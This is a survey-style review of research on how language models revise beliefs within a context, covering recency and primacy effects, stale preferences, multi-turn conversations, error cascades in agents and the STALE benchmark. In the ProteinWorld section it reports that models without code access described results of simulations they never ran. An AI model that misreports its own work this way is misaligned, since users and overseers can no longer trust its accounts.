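With two possibilities, this multiplies the log-odds by γ, so the reader in the table has a γ of 0.5. The best-fitting γ was below 1 for every model, and lower for models trained to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models systematically discount older evidence. Some discounting was correct, because a filter with γ = 1 would have adapted too slowly after the change, and the results don't show that the models discounted too much.

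### Newer dates and recent demand

Many search systems use a language model to rerank the results of a first search by relevance. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models rerank 100 passages per query, first without dates and then with invented publication dates. The dates were one year apart, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the last. Adding them made the top ten passages newer by an average of 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and the set of queries, and moved one passage 95 places.

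The researchers also asked models to choose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. They then added a 1980 date to the preferred passage and a 2025 date to the other. On average, this reversed up to 25 per cent of the choices.

Both measures may exaggerate the bias. The top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so any passage that moved into it would have made it newer, even if the model had ignored the dates. In the pairwise test, adding any text might have reversed some close choices. Giving every passage the same date would show how many of these changes occur without a difference in dates. The effect was also far smaller than the 90-year shift in the top ten that sorting purely by date would have produced. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the larger ones were less affected.

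Repeated decisions offer a clearer standard. In the newsvendor problem, a seller must order stock before knowing the day's demand, and unsold stock is worthless. The best order q satisfies

F(q) = (price − cost) / price

where F(q) is the probability that demand is at most q. If each item costs 3 and sells for 12, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300, the best order is 225. It is still 225 after a day on which only 40 customers came, because each day's demand is independent of the last.

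People ordering stock often order less after a slow day and more after a busy one, which economists call demand-chasing. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 8B over several rounds and report in *Large Language Newsvendor* that the models did this even more than people. Demand-chasing would be sensible if demand drifted over time, but here it is a recency bias. The models' biases persisted even when the researchers gave them the formula for the best order. GPT-4 departed furthest from the best orders overall, while GPT-4o came close to them.

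A strong reaction to new data isn't always recency bias. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* tests for overreaction using the fact that a rational reasoner can't predict the direction of its own next update. If high beliefs tend to fall and low ones tend to rise, the reasoner is overreacting. The overreaction mentioned earlier occurred mostly at the first step, where the data overwrote most of the models' initial beliefs. Later updates were closer to the right size. The models gave too little weight to their prior beliefs, rather than too much to the latest result.

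### Models that favour the first item

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand et al., 2026) measured how the position of a piece of evidence affects a model's judgment. Models read summaries of biology experiments and estimated the probability that a related hypothesis was true. The researchers placed one strongly supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten and kept the other nine in the same order. The hypothesis concerned a fixed fact, so the position should not have mattered.

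The table shows, in decibans, how much more the result raised the model's belief when it came first than when it came later. One deciban multiplies the odds by about 1.26, which would raise a probability of 50 per cent to about 56 per cent. Ibis0 is a group of models that the researchers trained on this task, starting from Qwen3-30B.

| Model | Extra effect in first place (decibans) | 95% interval |
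|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | 0.82 to 1.22 |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | +0.69 | 0.21 to 1.18 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| Ibis0, without reasoning | +0.18 | 0.10 to 0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 |

Four of the seven models had a primacy bias. GPT-5.6 Sol had no measurable bias in either direction, and Claude Opus 5 slightly favoured later positions, by less than two percentage points at even odds. Reasoning moved both Qwen3 and Ibis0 towards later positions by about half a deciban. The classifier made the most accurate forecasts but had the largest primacy bias, so a model can forecast well and still be affected by order.

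In the same benchmark, the size of the updates was a bigger problem than the order of the evidence. Without reasoning, Qwen3's updates were about eight times larger than the outcomes justified. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also updated too much, but by a smaller margin.

Models can also be more likely to keep an existing opinion when they see the supporting evidence first. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave models one document supporting their initial answer to a disputed question and one opposing it. Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5 per cent more likely to keep its answer when the supporting document came first. The effect was small but went in the same direction in all four models tested.

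The effects are much larger when a model has to find an answer rather than weigh evidence. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions about images. The models were 16 to 26 percentage points more accurate when the retrieved item containing the answer came first than when it came last. Search engines normally put the best result first, so favoring the first item may often help outside such tests.

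*Bias by Necessity* (2026) argues that primacy and order-dependence follow mathematically from causal masking, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. It also claims that removing these biases exactly would take a number of steps that grows factorially with the number of items (10! is about 3.6 million). Some dependence on order may therefore be unavoidable, but the results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 suggest that it can be very small and need not favour early items.

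### What order effects in people suggest

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model to explain why people sometimes favour early evidence and sometimes late evidence. In a simplified version, a person holds a belief S between 0 and 1 and adjusts it after each item of strength a:

Supporting item: S_new = S + a (1 − S)

Contrary item: S_new = S − a S

Ibrahim and Shehata describe a contrast effect in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*: the stronger a belief is, the more it loses from contrary information and the less it gains from supporting information. Suppose a belief starts at 0.5 and each item of information has a strength of 0.4. A supporting item followed by a contrary one moves the belief to 0.7 and then 0.42. In the opposite order, it moves to 0.3 and then 0.58. Although the two items should cancel out, the belief ends up shifted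 in the direction of the later one.

Order has no effect in this model when all the items are supporting, because each one reduces the remaining doubt by a fixed proportion. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) states the same prediction for evidence that is all positive or all negative. In experiments with people, *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found recency effects when the evidence was mixed. These effects were larger when the items differed more, and they persisted after training.

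Hogarth and Einhorn also predicted that the evidence people favour depends on when they are asked for a judgement. People who give a judgement after every item would favour late evidence when the series is mixed. Those who give only one judgement, after a short, simple series, would favour early evidence, because they start from the first item and make one adjustment for all the rest.

Several results for language models fit this pattern. The models in the newsvendor task made a decision every round and followed recent demand. The models tested by Naphade and by Igoe and colleagues answered once, after reading all the evidence, and most of them favoured the first item. Reasoning lets a model go through the evidence one item at a time before it answers, which might explain why reasoning moved Qwen3 and Ibis0 towards later positions. But these studies differ in many other ways, so the pattern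 is only suggestive. A proper test would give one model the same evidence in the same order and vary only whether it answers after each item or once at the end.

The analogy may also be wrong, because a transformer can return to all the original evidence each time it answers, while a person may remember only their latest judgement. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) examined a model trained to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule over five rounds of recommendations and feedback. Accuracy fell by 28 per cent when the researchers blocked attention so that each recommendation could use only the previous round's feedback, but by only 16 per cent when the model could use all the earlier feedback directly at the last round. The model therefore seems to have formed its belief mainly from all the evidence at once. Its belief could still depend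 on order, since its attention may favour some positions, but not for the reason that Hogarth and Einhorn gave.

### Writing out the calculation

A model that calculates probabilities explicitly can avoid order effects, since a sum is the same in any order. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested this with ProteinWorld, an invented environment in which a model identifies one of eight fictional proteins from up to six experiments. The prompt contains the starting probabilities, all results so far and the exact rules that link proteins to results. The researchers measured how far the model's probabilities q were from the correct ones p using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when they agree:

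D = Σ p(θ) ln(p(θ) / q(θ))

Without reasoning, none of the five models updated accurately, even in the simpler version of the task. By the end, they gave the right protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal reasoner did. With reasoning, divergence from the ideal reasoner was close to zero, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal reasoner throughout. The remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes.

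In a harder version, the correct probabilities had no exact formula and required simulation. Without a way to run code, Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly, and models reported results of simulations they had never run. With access to Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

These results are consistent with the overreaction in the biology benchmark. ProteinWorld specifies how strongly each result should count, while the models in the biology benchmark had to judge this themselves. Reasoning can make a model combine pieces of evidence correctly even if it still misjudges how strong each piece is.

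### An old value mentioned again

Mentioning an old value late in a conversation should not affect the answer. Guo and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on CICM's preference dialogues. The user stated a current preference long before the question and, in some dialogues, mentioned the old one again shortly before the question. They also varied how recently the user had updated a different preference, such as one about music when the question was about meals.

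When the old value came up again near the end of the dialogue, Qwen answered with it in 75.5 to 94.5 per cent of dialogues, even when the user had updated a different preference more recently. When the old value did not come up again and the user updated a different preference just before the question, Qwen answered with an old value in 16.0 per cent of dialogues and with the other preference's value in 16.5 per cent. The latest value in the conversation therefore led to frequent errors only if it belonged to the preference in question.

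These figures exaggerate the effect of position, because a reader could take the late mention to mean that the user had gone back to the old preference. The late mention also repeats the old preference, and repetition can be persuasive in itself. Naphade found that DeepSeek-R1-8B changed its answer in 76.5 per cent of cases when given several paraphrases of one opposing document, compared with 67.6 per cent when given several different opposing documents.

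In a follow-up, Guo and colleagues changed the late message in 600 dialogues. In one version, they described the value as an earlier choice that was no longer current. In another, they replaced the mention of the value with neutral text. The table shows the percentages of correct and stale answers.

| Late message | Qwen2.5-7B: correct | Stale | GPT-4o: correct | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mention | 12.3 | 84.8 | 79.7 | 19.0 |
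| Mention marked as no longer current | 62.5 | 25.5 | 98.5 | 0.0 |
| Neutral text | 62.3 | 17.0 | 95.0 | 2.8 |

Most of the stale answers disappeared once the message made clear that the value was out of date. When the researchers instead clarified the question, by asking for the most recent explicit update and warning that later mentions were not updates, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 88.7 per cent but Qwen's fell to 7.3 per cent. They suggest that the warning may have drawn Qwen's attention to the earlier choices.

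Another test isolated the effect of position. The two dialogues in each of 600 pairs contained the same messages, including one that marked the old value as no longer current. That message came 20 to 32 messages before the question in one version and 2 to 8 messages before it in the other. Moving it closer raised Qwen's rate of stale answers from 14.8 to 36.7 per cent and lowered its accuracy from 58.8 to 46.7 per cent. This is a clear recency bias, because the message explicitly marked the value as outdated.

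Not all models show this effect. GPT-4o gave no stale answers with the outdated mention in either position, and its accuracy fell only from 98.3 to 96.5 per cent. In a further 180 scenarios on more varied subjects, moving the outdated mention closer raised stale answers from 21.7 to 27.8 per cent in Qwen, but not in Llama 3.1 8B or GPT-4o.

### How recency bias can cause stale answers

A model that favours recent text can still give outdated answers, because the latest text about a key does not always contain the key's most recent update, as with the old email in the launch example.

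The one-layer model of attention from the previous section can illustrate this. Suppose a value scores 3 points for belonging to the right key, 2 for being near the question and 1 for being the latest update to its key. These numbers are invented. The current value is far from the question and scores 4. The original mention of the old value scores 3, and so does a recent update to another key. A late mention of the old value scores 5. The softmax turns these scores into the following chances of selection:

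| Answer | Without the late mention | With the late mention |
|---|---|---|
| Current value | 58% | 22% |
| Old value of the same key | 21% | 69% |
| Value of another key | 21% | 8% |

The late mention scores highest because it has the right key and is near the question. Real models don't simply add up scores like this, but the example shows why a stronger preference for recent text would not reliably prevent stale answers. Although it would help when the latest text is an update, it would do harm when that text only repeats an old value. Models can also return an early value that has no late mention, as they did in some of the long streams with many keys, and recency bias can't explain those errors.

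## How a model's own earlier answers hold back revision

In the launch example, the agent worked out for itself that the booking deadline was 2 May and wrote it down. From then on, it received its own sentence as input along with everyone else's messages. A conclusion like this adds no information to the evidence behind it, and it usually leaves out how sure the model was. A model that treats it like any other fact in the history will revise it too slowly.

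### Counting a conclusion as evidence

Suppose an agent has to find out whether a caterer is free on 19 May, and starts at even odds. Evidence from an online calendar multiplies the odds that the caterer is free by four, which raises the probability to 80 per cent. The agent writes "The caterer is free on 19 May". It then reads an email that divides the odds by four, so the probability should return to 50 per cent.

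Let H be the hypothesis that the caterer is free, e the calendar entry and m the agent's sentence. The sentence should multiply the odds by

P(m | e, H) / P(m | e, not H) = 1

The ratio is 1 because the agent had seen only e when it wrote m. It would have been just as likely to write the sentence if the calendar had been wrong. An agent that mistakes the sentence for a second source, as reliable as the calendar, multiplies the odds by four again:

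| Step | Correct probability | Counting the sentence as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| The agent reads the calendar | 80% | 80% |
| The agent writes its conclusion | 80% | 94% |
| The agent reads the email | 50% | 80% |

If the agent now repeats its conclusion and counts the repetition as evidence too, its confidence returns to 94 per cent, though it has learned nothing new. The wording also adds to the problem, because "is free" sounds certain when the agent was only 80 per cent sure.

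An earlier conclusion is still useful if the evidence behind it is no longer available, for example after compaction. The model should then treat the conclusion as a substitute for that evidence rather than as additional evidence.

Language models don't explicitly calculate odds in this way, so the example shows an error they could make, not how they would come to make it. Much of the evidence that earlier answers hold back revision comes from conversations in which the user gives information bit by bit.

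### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will take until Jay is ready, then gives at most one more piece of information per turn. Other tasks included writing Python code, database queries and summaries. The model could answer at any point, and the conversation ended as soon as an answer was right, so a model often had several attempts.

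Even so, all 15 models did worse on every task when the pieces arrived in separate messages, scoring 39 per cent lower on average than with the complete instructions. GPT-4.1 fell from 96.6 to 72.6 per cent on code and from 93.0 to 46.0 per cent on database queries. When the same pieces arrived together in one message, models kept about 95 per cent of their original scores, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

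Splitting an instruction into just two pieces caused problems for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. A translation task that added two sentences each turn did not cause these problems. In translation, the models could keep their earlier work and add to it, whereas a new fact about the snowballs changes the whole answer.

Laban and Hayashi ran every conversation ten times to separate lost ability from lost reliability. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16 per cent on average, while unreliability rose by 112 per cent. The models could still solve most of the problems, but whether they did in a given conversation depended much more on chance.

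These measures exaggerate the contrast, because four of the six tasks mark answers only as right or wrong. If a model goes from ten correct runs out of ten to five, its 90th percentile stays at 100 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. A large drop in average accuracy can therefore appear entirely as lost reliability.

Making token selection less random didn't solve the problem. At the least random setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 points on complete instructions but stayed at about 30 on split instructions. A small difference in an early answer can change all the answers that follow.

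Early answers seem to cause much of the drop in performance. In the code and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when a model first tried to answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. A model that answers early has to guess the missing details, and may then keep its guesses. This is only a correlation, and the problems that models answer early may differ from those they answer late. But even the correct programs were 27 per cent longer than those written from complete instructions, which suggests that they kept parts of earlier attempts.

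Laban and Hayashi also tried repeating the user's information. The table shows average scores on four tasks.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then all pieces in a final message | 66.5 | 76.6 |

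The final message in the last row contains the same information as the single message in the second row, so the model no longer has to collect anything from earlier turns. It still scores 14 to 18 points lower than it does with the single message, so the conversation before the final message must be lowering its score.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, traced part of this harm to the model's own answers. They repeated the split maths problems and got results similar to Laban and Hayashi's. When they replaced the model's earlier answers with a placeholder and kept all the user's messages, accuracy partly recovered.

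Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models misunderstand what the user wants rather than losing any ability. This could explain why a model answers before it has all the information, but it explains less well why GPT-4o still did worse after the user had restated everything.

### Contextual inertia

In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "contextual inertia" for a model's tendency to stick to its earlier reasoning even after new information has made part of it invalid. Besides splitting instructions, they tested corrections, where the user first gave a complete maths problem with some wrong numbers and then corrected them one by one. This is closer to the launch example because the model's first answer is reasonable at the time and only later becomes wrong.

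The researchers asked GPT-4o to rate how closely each model's final answer followed the reasoning in its previous answer. The ratings were usually high, and about the same whether the final answer was right or wrong. The models therefore seemed to reuse earlier reasoning without checking whether it still applied.

GPT-4o also classified the cause of each wrong answer on problems that the tested model usually solved when given all the information at once. It attributed 70 to 90 per cent of these errors to earlier answers and the rest to new mistakes in the last turn. These figures depend on GPT-4o identifying the causes correctly. A stronger test would be to change the earlier answer and check whether the error disappeared.

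All four models tested solved more maths problems after corrections (58.5 to 81.4 per cent) than when the facts arrived in pieces (47.0 to 77.2 per cent). Contextual inertia therefore doesn't mean that models ignore most corrections. The models may have done better with corrections because their first answer already had the right structure and needed only new numbers.

Huang and colleagues looked for similar errors in real conversations. In one, a user asked for code using a method called UMAP and later wanted a different method, t-SNE, but the model kept a setting that suited only UMAP. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged that 104 of 729 answers by GPT-5.2 (14.3 per cent) contained an error or habit carried over from an earlier answer. These answers came from 59 of the 150 conversations.

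To rule out length as the cause, the researchers replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length and generated new responses. All 96 errors they retested disappeared. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model can't carry over something from an answer it hasn't seen. Generating a second response to the original history would have shown how many of the errors recur even with nothing changed.

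Xu and colleagues found that the model in BeliefTrack often failed to apply late corrections. One reason may be that, here too, its earlier lists stayed in the conversation.

### Errors that lead to more errors

A model's earlier answers can also do harm when the user never corrects anything. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned common words numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn, the user named a word and the model had to add its number to a running total. Most models almost always got the first step right. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the models tested over many turns without reasoning, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of the runs.

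The error rate here rose as the task went on. Long tasks would be difficult even if it had stayed constant. If each step is right with probability p, the probability of t correct steps in a row is pᵗ, which for p = 0.99 drops below one half at 69 steps.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest addition, so a wrong starting total did not itself count as an error.

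Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors increased. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and greater model size did not solve it, though it had largely solved the problem of length. They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text continues the pattern it sees, so another wrong answer becomes more likely after many wrong ones. Unlike double counting, self-conditioning doesn't require the model to rely on any particular earlier total.

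Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Prompting other models to write out their steps did not produce the same result. The reasoning models didn't refer back to their earlier answers, perhaps because their training rewarded correct results, or because the software had removed their earlier reasoning from the history.

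The two reasoning models Laban and Hayashi tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did about as badly as the others on split instructions. This may be because a model that answers a split instruction early has to guess, and longer answers leave more room for guesses. The reasoning models' answers were 33 per cent longer on average. In the running-total task, by contrast, the model never has to guess because it has all the information it needs at each turn.

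A wrong value can also persist without causing any new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process and number a series of records without reasoning. It made no numbering errors in 20 runs of 400 records. In another 20 runs, Serval added 10 to one number in the model's history. Every run continued from the wrong number, and none had corrected it 20 steps later. Each new number was still one higher than the last, so the scoring method that Sinha and colleagues used would have counted these steps as correct. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before every later record, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

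Agents make similar mistakes in more realistic work. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long data analyses, uses the term "cascade error" for a correct step that starts from a wrong earlier result. Errors specific to long tasks made up 52 per cent of GPT-5.4's failures, and cascade errors were the most common of these. Failing to recall earlier information was less common.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that after one tool call departed from the expected path, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to do so too. The comparison controls for the model and the task, but harder stretches within a task could still explain part of the increase. The paper describes a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond repair. If a contaminated run has probability r of recovering at each step and probability b of failing for good, its overall chance of recovery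 is r / (r + b). When b is 5 per cent, raising r from 5 to 45 per cent increases that chance from 50 to 90 per cent. An agent that notices its own mistakes can therefore recover from many of them, but the paper also cites evidence from 2,518 agent runs that agents rarely notice them.

### Keeping the last answer out of the next observation

In the experiments described so far, a model read new information and revised its answer in the same step. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated reading from revising in *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* They studied models that listen to speech in short chunks and label the speaker's emotion after each one. Such systems often include the previous label in the next prompt because emotions tend to last longer than one chunk.

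The researchers ran each of 120 chunks with all six possible previous labels. Qwen2-Audio's accuracy fell from 72.5 per cent without a previous label to 30.4 per cent with one. When the previous label was wrong, the model repeated it 71 per cent of the time. This rate varied by label, from about 5 per cent for one emotion to 98 per cent for another.

Five of the six labels were wrong in this test, so the test doesn't show how the system would perform in normal use. But accuracy was also much lower when the model received its own previous label. On one set of recordings, Qwen2-Audio was right 20.7 per cent of the time with that label and 69.6 per cent when it judged each chunk independently. Seven of the ten prompts tested told the model not to use the previous label, yet it repeated wrong labels at least 59.7 per cent of the time under every prompt.

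Removing the previous label would lose useful information. When the audio was ambiguous, a correct previous label raised accuracy by 17 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model and the recordings. Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish "inertia", a failure to update, from "volatility", an unwarranted update, which a system risks if it ignores the past.

Their method, EmoUpdate, first asks the model to judge the new audio without any history, which gives a probability q(y) for each emotion y. A separate calculation then brings in the previous probabilities p(y):

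p′(y) = ρ p(y) + (1 − ρ)(1 − p(y)) / (K − 1)

p_new(y) ∝ q(y) p′(y)

Here ρ is the probability that the emotion stays the same and K is the number of emotions. With two emotions, this is the same prediction step as for the meeting room that switches between free and occupied.

Suppose there was a 90 per cent probability that the speaker was calm, ρ is 0.9, and the new audio on its own suggests a 75 per cent chance that the speaker is upset. The prediction step lowers the probability of calm to 82 per cent, and the audio lowers it to 60 per cent, so the label stays "calm". If the next chunk sounds the same, the probability falls to 32 per cent and the label changes to "upset".

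EmoUpdate was more accurate than every alternative in all eight combinations of model and dataset, by 1 to 38 points. On one dataset, Qwen2-Audio scored 29 per cent with neither part of the method, 37 per cent with the calculation alone, 54 per cent with history-free listening alone, and 71 per cent with both. These scores give equal weight to steps with and without a change of emotion. The new prompts also specified which features of the voice to listen for, so better wording may account for some of the gain.

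### What the remedies give up

Laban and Hayashi advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to put all their requirements into one message and start again. This removes the model's earlier guesses, but also anything that exists only in the conversation, such as a design that the user approved by writing "yes, that one". Users can ask the model to collect their requirements, but it may include one of its own guesses, which in the new conversation would look like something the user had said.

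Hiding only the model's earlier answers is less drastic than deleting the whole history. In Huang and colleagues' tests on real conversations, replacing each answer with a one-sentence summary often worked better than keeping it in full. Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality slightly, and deleting the whole history lowered it a lot. About 36 per cent of the later messages made sense on their own, but others depended on the exact text of an answer. For example, one user asked for references and then wrote that "the second one" did not work, which can't be understood without the list.

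Huang and colleagues also trained a classifier to decide when to hide earlier answers. It retained more than 99 per cent of the performance achieved with the full history but reduced tokens by only 13 per cent. Sinha and colleagues found that removing the history reduced self-conditioning, while asking models to check their own answers helped only partly.

A model can avoid early guesses by waiting or asking questions until it has enough information, but the user then has no draft to react to. Chen and colleagues point out that waiting can't help with corrections, because the first message already looks complete.

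Training lets a model keep the full history. Chen and colleagues selected conversations in which the model did worse than it would have with all the information at once. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

R = V + α (Π_t π(m_t | full instruction, m_<t))^(1/n)

V is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. The second term, called the anchor, is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the original model would give the answer's n tokens if it received the full instruction in one message. The constant α sets the anchor's weight. The table shows the percentage of maths problems that each model solved.

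| Model | Pieces: before training | V only | V and anchor | Corrections: before training | V only | V and anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3 | 63.6 | 71.5 | 60.3 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8 | 80.3 | 85.7 | 66.9 | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.2 | 83.9 | 90.3 | 81.4 | 88.2 | 89.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.0 | 60.8 | 64.9 | 58.5 | 62.0 | 64.0 |

The anchor added 4 to 8 points when facts arrived in pieces. It made little difference with corrections, where most of the gain came from rewarding right answers. Training on maths also improved results on code by 4 to 18 points. Teaching the models to imitate correct answers was less reliable and made three of the four worse at handling corrections, though one fell by only half a point.

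In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models to respond to an instruction split across several messages as they would to the complete one. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92 to 100 per cent of their single-message performance. The paper reports that without such training, even frontier models perform worse when the instruction is split.

Both methods use the response to a single complete message as the standard. That suits a maths problem, where the path to the answer doesn't matter. In longer work, an earlier answer can become a commitment. If a colleague has already paid the caterer because the agent said 19 May was free, a later plan has to take the payment into account, even if the agent would have chosen another caterer had it known everything at the start. The models that Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained still followed their earlier reasoning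 closely when it had been sound, so they had not simply learned to ignore it. But the maths problems contained no such commitments, so the results don't show whether the models would respect them.

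## Facts that become false without being contradicted

The manager's message about 19 May also made the booking deadline of 2 May false without mentioning it. This is an example of implicit invalidation. In an explicit overwrite, such as the change of launch date itself, both statements give a value for the same key, and a reader can usually match them by their wording. In implicit invalidation, the two statements may share no words, so the reader needs further knowledge to connect them, in this case the venue's ten-day rule.

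Anyone who applies the rule gets 9 May, but other cases are open to dispute. Suppose the manager has agreed to give the opening speech on 19 May and later asks the agent to find flights to a family wedding abroad on 18 May. The manager may intend to fly back overnight, may have found another speaker, or may not have noticed the clash. The request is evidence that the plan has changed, but not proof.

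### STALE: 400 unannounced changes

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this kind of failure, which it calls implicit conflict. An implicit conflict occurs when a new message, together with general knowledge, implies that an earlier belief is false, and no message since the belief was formed has openly withdrawn it.

Half of the 400 scenarios are same-key conflicts. For example, a user lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. The other half are propagated conflicts, where the new message changes one key and the old fact depends on that key. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions breaking a leg. The booking deadline in the launch example is also a propagated conflict.

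Language models wrote the scenarios. One invented a person and an old statement, and another tried to write a later statement that would undermine the first without referring to it. The researchers placed the two statements in separate chat sessions and added 48 unrelated sessions, which brought the average history to about 152,000 tokens.

Chao and colleagues describe the scenarios as expert-validated. At least one team member with experience evaluating language models reviewed each scenario, and the team discussed ambiguous cases and rechecked a random sample at the end. Reviewers rejected pairs with only a loose connection and pairs that stated the change too openly. This check is reasonable, but most items may have depended on one person's view of whether the old fact still held.

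Each scenario has three questions, which makes 1,200 in total. For the cyclist with the broken leg, they would be:

- Noticing: does the user still commute by bike?
- Rejecting a false premise: since the user rides to work every day, can you create a maintenance plan for the bike?
- Acting unprompted: can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The model answers each question separately, so one question can't reveal the answer to another. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then judges the answers. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 95.8 per cent of 240 answers, and when they differed, it was more often too strict than too lenient.

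### Noticing a change and acting on it

The table shows percentages of correct answers. The last two rows are memory systems that use GPT-4o-mini to write their answers.

| Model or system | Noticing: same-key | Propagated | Rejecting: same-key | Propagated | Acting: same-key | Propagated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
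| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.0 | 25.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 42.0 | 23.5 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| CUPMEM | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 | 68.0 |

Chao and colleagues report a best result of 55.2 per cent, which is the highest average among the nine models that read the history directly, but their own memory system, CUPMEM, scored higher. Qwen3.5-27B scored twice as high as GPT-5.4, so a model's general ability is a poor guide to its score here.

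Models did worst when the question presupposed the outdated fact. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed 92 per cent of same-key changes when asked directly but rejected only 30 per cent of the false premises. In one example with LightMem, the model correctly answered that the user had moved from Seattle to Austin, but when a request for neighbourhood resources assumed the user lived in Seattle, it gave advice for Seattle.

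In ordinary conversation, a question that presupposes something can be evidence that it is true. A user who broke a leg months ago and now asks for help maintaining the bike they ride every day may well be cycling again. STALE largely avoids this problem because its loaded questions refer to "the user" in the third person, as though the person asking had missed the news. The researchers also checked that the new situation would still apply at the time of the question.

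### Why searching by similarity misses the change

Many memory systems convert each record and each question into a vector and retrieve the records whose vectors are closest to the question's. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and a record's vector m:

similarity = q · m / (|q| |m|)

A similarity measure based on shared subject matter places a request for a commute plan close to "I ride my bike to work" and far from "I broke my leg playing basketball". The injury is relevant only because cycling requires two working legs, a connection the measure does not capture.

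In LightMem, the old statement ranked first for 88.2 per cent of the noticing questions and the new one for 5.2 per cent. The new statement was among the top 20 results for 77.5 per cent of these questions, but the system still answered 56.1 per cent of those wrongly. For loaded questions, it failed in 99.0 per cent of cases where the search had found the new statement. Better search alone would therefore not be enough. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) found that retrieving both statements can lead a model to give the old answer even when one openly replaces the other.

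LightMem also looked up three existing records when the new statement arrived. In 60.5 per cent of cases these included the old statement, so the system could have detected the conflict, but it classified only 3.3 per cent of those old records as needing an update.

Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, improved the search by also looking for remarks that suggest a change in the user's life, such as signing a lease, regardless of the question. For each such remark, they searched for earlier statements it might affect. On their development examples, this raised the share of cases in which the search found both the remark and the earlier statement from 12.5 to 70.8 per cent. Across all 400 scenarios, the share was 58.0 per cent.

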